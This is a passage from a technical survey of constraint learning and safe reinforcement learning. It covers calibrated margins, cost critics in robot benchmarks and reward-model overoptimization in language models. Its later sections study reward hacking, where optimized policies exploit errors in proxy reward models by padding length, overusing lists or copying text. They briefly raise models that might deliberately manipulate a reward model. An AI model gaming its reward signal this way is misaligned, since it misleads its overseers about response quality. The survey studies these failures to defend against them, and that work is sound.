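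C-MICL nevertheless did well in tests by Ovalle and colleagues. On 100 objectives for the methane reactor, at least 90% of its designs met the true requirement with every type of model they tried. However, they checked their assumption on 1,000 random designs, not on the designs the solver chose. When Thind and colleagues ran C-MICL at its published setting on the same reactor, with different models and their own partly adversarial objectives, 33% of its designs violated the requirement. C-MICL's good results may therefore depend on which objectives the solver is given.

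### Ensembles and trust regions

Maragno and colleagues offer two other safeguards. One is an ensemble rule, under which the solver may choose a design only if no more than a set share of the models predict that it violates the constraint. In the food problem, they used 25 decision trees trained on different samples of the data. When all the trees, instead of only half, had to predict that a basket met the constraint, the chosen basket's true palatability rose by 11.3% and its cost by 2.5%. Its predicted palatability rose by 20.8%, nearly twice as much as its true palatability.

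The other safeguard is a *trust region*, also called a *validity domain*, which keeps the solver close to the training data. Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, warn that without one, a model's predictions at optimized solutions cannot be trusted. Maragno and colleagues use the *convex hull* of the training designs $x_i$, which contains every weighted average of them:

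$$x = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

In the food problem, this restriction cut the boosted trees' typical error on the chosen baskets from 0.50 to 0.13. The neural network's error fell to 0.03, the same as on held-out data. Most of the extra error in this problem therefore came from extrapolation.

A convex hull can be too loose or too tight. It may contain large gaps with no data, so Maragno and colleagues also group the data into clusters and give each cluster its own hull. With a hundred or more features, even an ordinary new example almost never falls inside the hull of the old ones, so they describe a version that lets the solver go a short distance outside the hull.

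Zhu and Burer (2025), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, tighten the hull instead. They add each training design's measured outcome and cost to its record, and require the new design, together with its predicted outcome and cost, to be a weighted average of these records. This excludes a design that looks ordinary but whose prediction is inconsistent with nearby data. In a pricing problem with a cap on demand, a variant of this method reduced the typical violation of the cap to 11% of what it was under simple upper and lower bounds, compared with 99% for the ordinary hull. But the solution's value was also about 11 times as far from the true optimum.

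In their case study of avocado prices, the solver without such limits set the price at the maximum of \$2.00 in seven of eight regions, although the historical average was \$1.14. It predicted a weekly profit of \$45.8 million, while typical revenue in an off-peak week had been \$31.1 million. With the extended hull, predicted profit fell to \$32.5 million, but the true profit is unknown in both cases.

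Trust regions do little about blind spots. In the example with $u$ and $v$, the training designs fill the whole square, so their convex hull reaches almost to the side where the violations are. Thind and colleagues also tested the convex hull on their two chemical systems. It was more expensive than any setting in their main comparison, and between 9 and 63 of every 200 designs still violated the constraints.

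These safeguards also cannot enforce a limit that nobody has included. Maragno and colleagues also designed chemotherapy for groups of patients with stomach cancer, maximizing predicted survival under limits on side effects. When they limited only the overall rate of severe side effects, 71% of groups stayed within the limit for blood toxicity, compared with 81% under the treatments doctors had given. Separate limits for each side effect raised the share to 82% but lowered average predicted survival from 12.5 months to 12.1. These results are estimates from other models, not outcomes in patients. Still, a norm model that adds different harms into one score could fail in the same way, because an agent could offset an increase in one harm by reducing another.

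### Refitting the model along the way

The methods described so far train one model on all the data before the solver starts. In *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)*, Öztekin, Öztoprak and Birbil (2026) fit a new model at every step. DCL selects the data nearest to the current design, fits a simple model to them, and finds the best design within their convex hull. It then moves to that design and repeats. The reasoning is that a model needs to be accurate only near the designs the solver visits.

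One test of the idea used a problem with 100 noisy data points and a true constraint that must not exceed zero. A single model fitted to all the data led the solver to a point where the constraint's value was about 32,000. The local models had much smaller errors. Even so, the local model accepted the point reached in 27 of DCL's 30 steps, while only six of the 30 steps ended at a point that met the true constraint. Many of the violations were small, but three of the accepted points exceeded the limit by more than 50.

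On the food-basket problem, DCL reached the same basket as a single neural network using simpler models, and its main advantage was computational. Öztekin and colleagues have not proved that the method converges and cannot yet certify that its final design is acceptable. They point out that when a design lies on the edge of the learned constraint, even a small error can determine whether it is a violation.

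### Calibrating on the solver's own choices

Thind and colleagues propose *selected-risk calibration* (SRC), which tests a margin on the designs the solver returns. The *selected risk* is the probability that the design returned for a random objective violates the true constraint.

A more familiar correction would keep the random designs and give more weight to those that resemble the solver's choices. Thind and colleagues prove that no such weighting can reproduce the solver's choices when those choices lie exactly on the edge of the learned constraint, because a random design has essentially no chance of landing there. In the two chemical systems, about two thirds of the solver's choices lay exactly on that edge.

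SRC works as follows:

1. The engineer prepares five candidate margins. One is the same everywhere, one grows in proportion to the error that a second model predicts, and the other three are mixtures of the two.
2. Using 100 objectives, the engineer scales each candidate until the chosen designs have the same average cost. This makes the comparison fair and needs no simulation.
3. The solver finds designs for 300 new objectives under each candidate, and the engineer simulates all of them. The candidate with the fewest violations wins, and its margin is now fixed.
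4. The solver finds designs for another 300 objectives under the winning margin. The engineer simulates these and certifies the margin if at most 19 are violations.

The threshold of 19 comes from a target risk of 12%. If the true risk were above 12%, the chance of seeing so few violations would be less than 0.00125. Thind and colleagues tested 40 margins, so the chance that any of their certificates is wrong is at most 40 × 0.00125, or 5%. The guarantee doesn't depend on any assumption about the model's errors. It holds because the last 300 objectives were not used to choose the margin, which is also why fresh labels can test a finished policy.

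Of the 40 margins, 28 passed. Thind and colleagues rechecked 22 of these on 200 further objectives each, and none had a violation rate above 0.05, against the target of 0.12. They also rechecked eight of the failed margins, which had rates between 0.13 and 0.20. When they repeated the certification with new objectives, 39 of the 40 decisions were the same.

Certifying one margin took 1,800 simulator calls, with 1,500 used to choose among the candidates and 300 for the final test. The training set in the comparison of methods contained only 1,000 designs. If no candidate passes, the engineer has no approved margin after those calls.

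For that comparison, Thind and colleagues fitted a more flexible correction directly to the model's errors at the solver's choices and at other points near the edge. They adjusted every method to the same average cost. The table gives violation rates when each method cost as much as C-MICL at its published setting, averaged over the runs that allowed a comparison with SRC.

| Method | Methane reactor | Williams–Otto plant | Hanoi water network |
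|---|---|---|---|
| SRC's correction | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| C-MICL | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| C-MICL with SRC's extra data | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Ensemble of five models | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Larger constant margin | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Box around the training data | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Across all budgets, SRC's correction had no more violations than the alternative in 57 of 62 comparisons. The extra data explain much of its lead over C-MICL in the methane reactor but almost none in the water network. The ensemble did slightly better than SRC in the water network, where the learned model was already very accurate. With only a quarter of the budget, SRC's violation rates were 0.42, 0.18 and 0.35, so avoiding violations still takes a larger budget even when the solver's choices are checked.

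The procedure could carry over to norms if people, instead of the simulator, judged a sample of an agent's choices. The developer would have to freeze the agent first, since further training would change its choices and invalidate the certificate, just as a different solver would here. The test tasks would also have to resemble those the agent is used for. Even then, an acceptable average could include a serious risk on one kind of task. With five equally common kinds of task, an overall risk of 12% could mean a 60% risk in one and none in the others.

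A limit of 12% would also be far too high for most serious harms. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.1%, judges would need to examine about 3,000 of the agent's choices and find no violations. They would also have to detect every violation in that sample, as the simulator could for benzene output and water pressure.

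## Robot-control benchmarks with known costs

Robot simulators also measure violations exactly, but they give the agent these measurements while it learns. In Safety Gym, a widely used set of tasks, a simulated robot drives to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box, and the program assigns a cost when the robot hits an obstacle or presses the wrong button. In other tasks, built on the physics simulator MuJoCo, a robot receives reward for running and incurs a cost for running too fast. The designers wrote these norms into the program, so the agent doesn't have to learn what counts as a violation.

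It does have to forecast its violations. A robot may touch nothing for the next second and still be heading for a collision. A neural network called a *cost critic* therefore learns to predict the total cost that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$:

$$Q_C(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t c_t\Big]$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost $t$ steps later and γ is the discount factor. Researchers can check the forecast by running the policy for many episodes and averaging the cost.

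These benchmarks show how much can go wrong even when violations are judged correctly, but they don't test errors in the judging itself. Suppose a norm model supplied the costs and missed 30% of violations. A critic that predicted those costs perfectly would forecast 7 for a policy whose true cost is 10. Running more episodes would not reveal the error, because the norm model would score those episodes too.

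### How underestimates spread

The critic learns partly from its own forecasts. After each step, training moves $Q_C(s,a)$ towards

$$c + \gamma\,Q_C(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $a'$ is the action the policy takes there. A policy that is trying to reduce its cost favours actions whose cost is underestimated, and each underestimate becomes part of the target for the action before it. With γ = 0.99, an underestimate of 1 lowers the estimate ten steps earlier by about 0.9, and a hundred steps earlier by about 0.37, if the policy always leads there. Overestimates spread less, because the policy avoids the actions concerned.

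Experience can correct an underestimate, since the simulator returns the true cost whenever the agent takes the action. Wu and colleagues expect larger errors in *off-policy* methods, which reuse data from earlier versions of the policy. Those data may contain few examples of what the current policy does.

Near the cost limit, even a slight underestimate of the cost also moves the penalty weight λ the wrong way. In the exact mathematical problem, the best λ for a fixed policy is infinite if the estimated cost is over the limit and zero if it is under, so a tiny error can switch λ from one extreme to the other. Training changes λ in small steps, which reduces the effect, but λ keeps moving the wrong way while the error lasts.

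Wu and colleagues tested SAC-Lag, a standard off-policy method with an adjustable λ, by comparing its critic's estimates with the average cost over 100 test episodes. The critic severely underestimated cost, and the method often exceeded the cost limit. Gao and colleagues ran a similar check with 1,000 episodes on CPO and PID Lagrangian, two methods that learn from fresh data. CPO solves the constrained problem directly at each update and keeps the new policy close to the old one. PID Lagrangian sets λ according to how far the cost is over the limit, how long it has been over and how fast it is rising. Both methods underestimated cost throughout training in several environments. The bias therefore does not depend on reusing old data or on one particular rule for λ.

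Another experiment by Wu and colleagues comes close to varying task pressure. They increased the number of training updates that competing off-policy methods made per simulator step, from as few as 1 to as many as 20. This raised reward but did not bring the methods closer to meeting the cost limit. The extra updates also train the critic, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a stronger search for reward. But it suggests that extra training on the same data does not correct underestimated costs.

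### Raising the forecast

Wu and colleagues' method, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains an ensemble of four to six cost critics and uses their average plus $k$ standard deviations as the forecast. In almost every task they set $k$ to 0.5. If the errors were normally distributed and the standard deviation were correct, the forecast would be above the true cost of a single action only 69% of the time, so it is far from a reliable upper bound. The added margin probably mainly offsets the average underestimate. Early in training on one button-pressing task, even the raised forecast was not above the true cost, which Wu and colleagues attribute to how rarely costs occurred in that task.

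Removing the adjustment by setting $k$ to zero, with everything else unchanged, still increased violations significantly, and on two of the button tasks the agent never settled within the limit. A large $k$ lowered cost further but also reduced reward.

The other half of CAL makes the penalty respond faster. Ordinary training waits for λ to rise or fall step by step, so the policy tends to swing back and forth across the limit. The *augmented Lagrangian* replaces λ in the policy update with

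$$\tilde\lambda = \max\{0,\ \lambda + \rho\,(\tilde J_C - d)\}$$

where $\tilde J_C$ is the raised forecast of the policy's cost, $d$ is the limit and ρ sets the strength of the response. If λ is 5, ρ is 10 and $d$ is 10, a forecast of 10.3 immediately raises the weight to 8. A forecast of 9.7 lowers it to 2, and anything below 9.5 removes the penalty.

The policy then stays in roughly the same region and collects more data there, and the critics' forecasts converge. As they converge, the safety margin shrinks and the agent can move closer to the true limit. Convergence alone would be weak evidence of accuracy, since the networks can converge on the same wrong value. Wu and colleagues therefore compared the raised forecast with the measured cost and found that the forecast gradually approached the true value.

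A simpler remedy is to train two cost critics and always use the higher estimate. Gao and colleagues found that this reduced the underestimate in two navigation tasks but did not eliminate it. They attribute the rest to remaining correlation between the two networks, a problem that limits ensembles in general.

Their own method, MICE, adds cost near places where the agent has already got into trouble. It keeps a memory of recent situations in which the simulator charged a cost. For each new situation, it finds the ten most similar ones in memory and calculates an extra cost

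$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\xi}{l_i^2 + \xi}}$$

where $l_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th remembered situation and ξ is 0.001. If all ten are identical to the new situation, the extra cost is about 3.2 before rescaling. At a distance of 0.1 it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.1. MICE multiplies this by a weight that rises when the critic's forecast is below the cost measured in recent episodes and falls when it is above. The weight also fades over the course of training, so that the critic can converge on the true cost.

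Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four Safety Gym tasks and four running tasks, with a cost limit of 25, ten million training steps and six runs per method. MICE kept the running robots within the limit throughout training. In Safety Gym, it significantly reduced violations while earning reward similar to or higher than that of the alternatives. The gap between forecast and measured cost shrank towards zero.

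To check whether the memory mattered, they replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A larger margin therefore does not guarantee fewer violations if it doesn't depend on where the danger is. A constant margin also helped little in the chemical plants.

The memory depends on the simulator to identify unsafe situations correctly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real cost signals may be noisy, and suggest storing situations whose expected future cost is high, so that one faulty reading matters less. This would help with random errors, but not with a violation that a norm model always misses.

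Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, make the critics cautious in another way. In their method, COX-Q, each critic predicts a range of possible total costs instead of a single average. The method pools the predictions, discards the lowest few and averages the rest. For example, if one critic predicts 0, 2, 4 and 10, and another predicts 1, 3, 5 and 15, discarding the two lowest values raises the average from 5 to 6.5.

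Discarding the lowest predictions adds a margin even when the critics agree. If two critics both predict 0, 2, 4 and 10, their average is 4, and discarding the two zeros raises it to 5.3. An adjustment based on their disagreement would add nothing. But if both critics predict only zeros, the result is still zero, so the method can correct an underestimate only when at least one critic predicts some chance of a cost.

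### Caution towards unfamiliar actions

Conservative safety critics, the method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, tie caution to the data instead. The critic predicts the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot falling over. Besides fitting the observed outcomes, training raises its estimates for actions that the current policy chooses and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. If the critic could set every estimate separately, each update would give

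$$Q_C(s,a) = \text{target} + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where π is the current policy, $\pi_{\text{data}}$ gives the frequency of each action in the data and α is the degree of caution, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues set to 0.5. An action that the policy chooses as often as the data do gets no adjustment. One that it chooses twice as often has its estimated failure probability raised by 0.5, which is a severe penalty. Averaged over the policy's choices, the adjustment equals α times the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the data, the same measure that Laidlaw and colleagues used to limit reward hacking.

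In the three-plan example, an ensemble could not protect the agent if its models agreed about plan C. This method could if C was rare in the data, because its penalty depends on how far the policy has moved, not on whether several models disagree. Like a KL penalty, it would also penalize a harmless plan that was equally rare.

During training, the agent samples up to 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated failure probability. Choosing the lowest of 100 noisy estimates tends to underestimate the risk, so the critic's deliberate overestimates have to be large enough to outweigh this. They appear to have been large enough in five simulated robot tasks, where the method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better reward. One earlier method, which used an ensemble of 20 critics, also came close to zero failures eventually,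 but it took longer.

Offline agents need such caution more. Tao and colleagues point out that these agents often exploit gaps in the data, where estimates are too optimistic. Their method, FASP, fills the gaps with artificial examples. It trains a generative model on the recorded behaviour, produces variations on that behaviour and uses a classifier to select those that look unsafe or unlike the data. Training then raises the cost estimates and lowers the reward estimates for these examples.

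FASP labels recorded behaviour by the worst single discounted cost within a fixed number of later steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an action that leads to a crash of cost 1 ten steps later scores 0.90, even if nothing goes wrong in between. This catches actions that are harmless in themselves but make a later violation unavoidable. The paper reports competitive reward and especially strong safety results on a standard set of offline tasks, but the labels can be no more accurate than the recorded costs.

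### How much reward caution costs

The clearest figures come from Ma and colleagues. Their agent plans inside a learned simulator and adds κ times the simulator's uncertainty to each predicted cost. After every episode, their method, CAP, updates κ from the real cost $J_C$:

$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \kappa + \eta\,(J_C - d)\}$$

where η is a step size. If the policy is over the limit, the agent becomes more cautious, and if there is room to spare, it becomes less so.

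They compared this rule with fixed values of κ in two tasks. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot runs under a speed limit. In Car-Racing, the agent sees only images and must never skid, so the cost limit is zero. Reward and cost are averages at the end of training. Violations count the episodes over the limit, out of 100 for HalfCheetah and 200 for Car-Racing.

| κ | HalfCheetah reward | Cost (limit 152) | Violations | Car-Racing reward | Cost (limit 0) | Violations |
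|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 198.1 | 80 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 179.9 | 70 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 111.5 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 |
| 10 | −37 | 5.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |
| Adjusted during training | 1,456 | 144.3 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |

In both tasks, raising the caution parameter κ from 0 to 0.1 increased reward and reduced cost, probably because an agent that trusts a faulty simulator also makes mistakes about reward. Too much caution stopped the agent from learning to run or drive at all.

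Compared with no caution, the adjusted κ gave up 8% of the reward in HalfCheetah and 19% in Car-Racing. In HalfCheetah, speed both earns reward and incurs cost, so some of that reward was available only to an agent that broke the limit. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that trains without a learned simulator, is a fairer comparison because it also respects the limit. It earned 1,437 at a cost of 150.7 after ten times as many steps, and CAP gave up no reward relative to it. A fixed κ of 1 would have avoided the last 1.7 violations but given up a further 25% of the reward.

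The same pattern appeared in 100 small random grid worlds, where Ma and colleagues could solve each planning problem exactly. With no penalty, the average reward was 0.500, and about 10 of the 30 policies produced during training broke the limit. A fixed κ of 0.1 reduced the average number of violating policies to 0.7 but lowered the reward to 0.454. The adjusted κ eliminated violations and kept the reward at 0.494. It started high, because it was halved from 10 only until the problem had a solution, and was then relaxed as the agent gathered data.

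This success depends on measuring the real cost after each episode. If a norm model supplied $J_C$ and the agent found a violation that the model missed, CAP could lower κ, making the agent less cautious just as the agent began to exploit the error. Even with true costs, raising κ barely affects an unsafe action that the simulator predicts with high confidence to be harmless.

It is harder to calculate how much reward the other methods gave up to reduce violations, because their results are mostly presented as learning curves. Bharadhwaj and colleagues found that a stricter failure limit slowed the growth of reward in every environment. Wu and colleagues do give figures for a real advertising platform, where an agent placed bids for 47,244 advertisers and had to meet each one's target for return on spending. The developers could update the agent only once a week. In this test, caution went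 with higher revenue. In the fourth week, CAL brought in payments of 226 on a normalized scale and missed 17.3% of the targets, while the best of four competing methods brought in 96 and missed 19.5%.

### Violations while the agent is learning

A robot may crash many times while learning a safe policy. Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that an agent whose only safety signal is whether it has just failed must fail a few times to learn what failure looks like. Even with the permitted failure probability set to zero, their agents failed fairly often at first because the critic was still inaccurate. The failure rate fell below the chosen limits after about 500 episodes. Starting the critic with 1,000 examples that people had labeled safe or unsafe reduced failures in a car-driving task.

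Bharadhwaj and colleagues derive a bound on the failure probability after every update, but it can be too loose to be useful. The bound includes an allowance for how much a single update can change the policy's behaviour. At the paper's settings, with γ at 0.99 and a KL divergence of at most 0.01 per update, this allowance is 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$, the largest average change in predicted failure that the new policy causes in any situation. If $\epsilon_C$ is only 0.01, the allowance is 14, which is useless as a bound on a probability. The critic's overestimates can cancel this allowance, but they would have to average at least 0.14, when the permitted failure probability in most of the experiments was 0.03. Bharadhwaj and colleagues recognise that overestimating this much could leave the agent with no acceptable action, so they stop searching for one after 100 attempts and accept that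 the guarantee fails early in training. Gao and colleagues' bound for MICE contains the same allowance.

Li and colleagues address the cost of exploration more directly. Their method, COX-Q, uses optimistic forecasts of reward and cost to explore, but cautious ones to train its policy. It limits how far each exploratory action may depart from the policy's usual one. If the cost limit is 10, the average cost forecast is 8 and the forecast rises by 4 per unit of departure, the agent may depart by at most half a unit. When the forecast is already over the limit, the agent may explore only in directions that do not raise it, and the method searches for one that lowers cost without sacrificing reward. COX-Q also reduces the maximum departure when the costs measured in recent episodes are too high.

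Li and colleagues tested COX-Q on running, navigation and simulated driving in dense traffic. They report that it learned from relatively little data, performed competitively on safety in tests and kept the cost incurred during data collection under control. But COX-Q limits exploration using the same critics that learn from the data it collects. They note that this works poorly when the cost estimates are unreliable, especially early in training. They suggest combining it with a learned simulator or with a separate analysis of which situations the agent can still escape from.

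## Measurements of overoptimization in language models

Most of the studies described so far tested agents at a single level of task pressure, or changed something else along with it. Language model researchers have raised the pressure in small steps and plotted the true score at each one. They usually optimize against a *reward model*, which learns from choices between pairs of responses to score how good a response is. These experiments have no separate task reward, because the language model only searches for responses that the reward model scores highly. A response that the reward model overrates corresponds to a missed violation. The results therefore show how quickly a search finds a learned model's errors, but not how often those errors would involve a broken norm.

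### A gold model in place of people

Human judges would have to label a huge number of responses to trace such a curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller models, the proxy, and used the gold model only to check the result.

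They applied pressure in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model trains on the proxy's scores. The researchers measured the pressure by the KL divergence from the starting model, which for best-of-n is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original model is 1.4 nats for 10 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. With both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, the average score from the gold reward model first rose and then fell, while the score from the proxy reward model kept rising.

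One prompt in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 candidate responses, a proxy with 12 million parameters selected "A sponge". From 100, it selected a response about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000, it selected a response about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than its score for "A sponge". So the gold model makes mistakes too, and the curves measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model's scores rather than from people's judgement.

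### Where the curves peak

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score, measured from its starting value in standard deviations, closely followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In each formula, α reflects how much real improvement the optimization brings, and β reflects how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Each method has its own values of α and β. The second formula cannot hold near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

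A curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$ for best-of-n and $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$ for reinforcement learning, which gives:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance $d$ at which the whole gain is lost | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

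(One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the highest best-of-n score, but it is the distance at which that score occurs.)

For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 candidates. With 60,000 candidates, the score falls only to 1.16. Losing the whole gain would take a KL divergence of 25, or about 200 billion candidates, so the compute needed for sampling limits the damage.

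Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its starting point. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79 at a KL divergence of 20. It falls to 0.79 at a divergence of 100 and to zero at 148. The peak is very sensitive to β. Lowering β to 0.32 moves the peak to a divergence of 70 and raises it to 2.68. In the experiments, β fell steadily as the proxy reward model grew, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed, so policies could be optimized further against larger reward models before the gold score peaked.

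Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

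The shape of the curves also indicates which kind of error is responsible. Suppose the proxy score equals the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Then each point of proxy gain brings an expected true gain of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the true score and the noise in the proxy have equal variance, half of the gain in the proxy score is real. Noise of this kind makes the proxy overstate the gain, but it can't make the true score fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore attribute most of the fall to extrapolation. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and the proxy may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

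### KL penalties and the amount of data

In reinforcement learning, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but left the gold score about the same. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as early stopping would. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a KL penalty can keep a policy from moving far enough to reach the proxy's errors, but it does not produce better responses at the same divergence.

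A developer must then decide how far to optimize the policy. The 2022 experiments showed that more comparisons help and that a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons does barely better than chance, but they produced no simple rule for how the amount of data affects the result. Aouad and colleagues derived one in September 2026. Their theorem, described earlier, implies that the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons $M$, and that the best achievable gain grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$.

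To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that any best-of-n search reached. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, while $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3% and $M$ itself 57.1%. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 40%.

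The data clearly rule out fast growth, but the evidence for the exact formula is weaker. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation for the same proxy and fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. The search also stopped at 8,192 candidates, a KL divergence of about 8, so the true peak for the largest data sets may be beyond that point.

The reassessment changes how a developer should set the KL budget, but it does not retest the finding about KL penalties, because Aouad and colleagues never trained a language model against their proxies. They used best-of-n, and they also calculated what an ideal KL-penalized policy would do by giving more weight to sampled responses with high proxy scores. This calculation cannot show whether a penalty changes the path that real training takes.

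### Several reward models at once

Developers often add up several reward models, each for a different quality. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studied a small case in which GPT-2, an early language model, wrote the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the model's wording matched the line a person had written. The other measured whether the model's line had the same intent as the person's, such as asking a question. The study used the average of several other automatic measures of text quality and variety as the ground truth.

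When the model was trained on either reward alone, the true score rose and then fell. The reward level at which the score starts to fall is called the *proxy point*. A surface fitted to the true score as a function of both rewards peaked at a different point from the two separate proxy points. The safe level for one reward therefore depends on the level of the other.

Their most successful method treats the proxy points as targets and otherwise keeps the model close to where it started:

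$$\min_\pi\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_1(\pi) = \theta_1,\;\; J_2(\pi) = \theta_2$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average rewards, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the targets. Each target has its own multiplier, which can become negative when the reward exceeds the target, and training then lowers the reward.

This method ended with a higher true score than ordinary training with fixed weights, even with the same number of preliminary runs for both. It was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results, as did targets that ignored the interaction between the rewards. Another version kept maximizing the combined reward while holding each part below its proxy point. It stayed within these limits but performed worse, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable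 training.

Finding a proxy point requires measuring the true score. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge this, and their faster variant, which finds the targets during a single run, also checks the true score periodically. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a learned reward model. It uses a gold model to locate the proxy point in several runs and keeps the most conservative result.

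A developer who combines a task reward with a norm model may face the same difficulty. Once predicted harm falls below some level, reducing it further may no longer reduce violations. That level could change whenever the task does, and the developer could find it only by using true violation labels.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble of reward models offers protection without true labels, at least against errors that its members do not share. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the gold-model design with five proxies and combined their scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four proxies score a bad response 0.2 and the fifth scores it 3. The average is 0.76, the lowest score is 0.2, and the average minus half the variance is 0.13. If all five share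 the error and score the response 3, all three methods return 3.

The experiments used a gold model of 7 billion parameters and, in some runs, reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human judges. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. Compared with single proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

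Overoptimization was harder to eliminate in reinforcement learning, where the cautious rules reduced it but also needed a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to remove it. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. These results are consistent with the 2022 finding that a penalty acts like early stopping, but they suggest that a weak penalty is useful once an ensemble has removed some of the errors.

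Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the proxies during training. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximized the average, but by only about 20% when the objective penalized variance. The policy that maximized the average was evidently moving towards responses that only some of the proxies overrated.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human labels. They pretrained five language models differing only in random seed, then trained five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on data like the training data, but they diverged under optimization. Two reward models from different pretrained models chose a different best response from the same 16 candidates more than half the time.

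Ensembles whose members came from different pretrained models worked best. On a summarization task with best-of-n sampling, a larger reward model scored the summaries these ensembles chose higher than summaries from the starting model 90% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for summaries chosen by an ensemble built on one pretrained model and 85.3% for those chosen by a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, where the policy moved further from the starting model, single reward models often showed overoptimization, while the more diverse ensembles seldom did.

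However, the larger reward model had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share the errors it was supposed to detect. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model as the judge instead, they found more overoptimization.

### How shared errors survive

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked at what the optimized models wrote:

- A model trained to be helpful put about half of its answers in the form of a list, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
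- A model trained to write good summaries doubled their length and copied longer passages from the original.
- A model trained to write factually accurate summaries made them shorter and left out numbers.

The ensembles did not prevent any of this, because their members all scored the changes as improvements. The researchers think this happens because optimization moves the policy far from the training data, where every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

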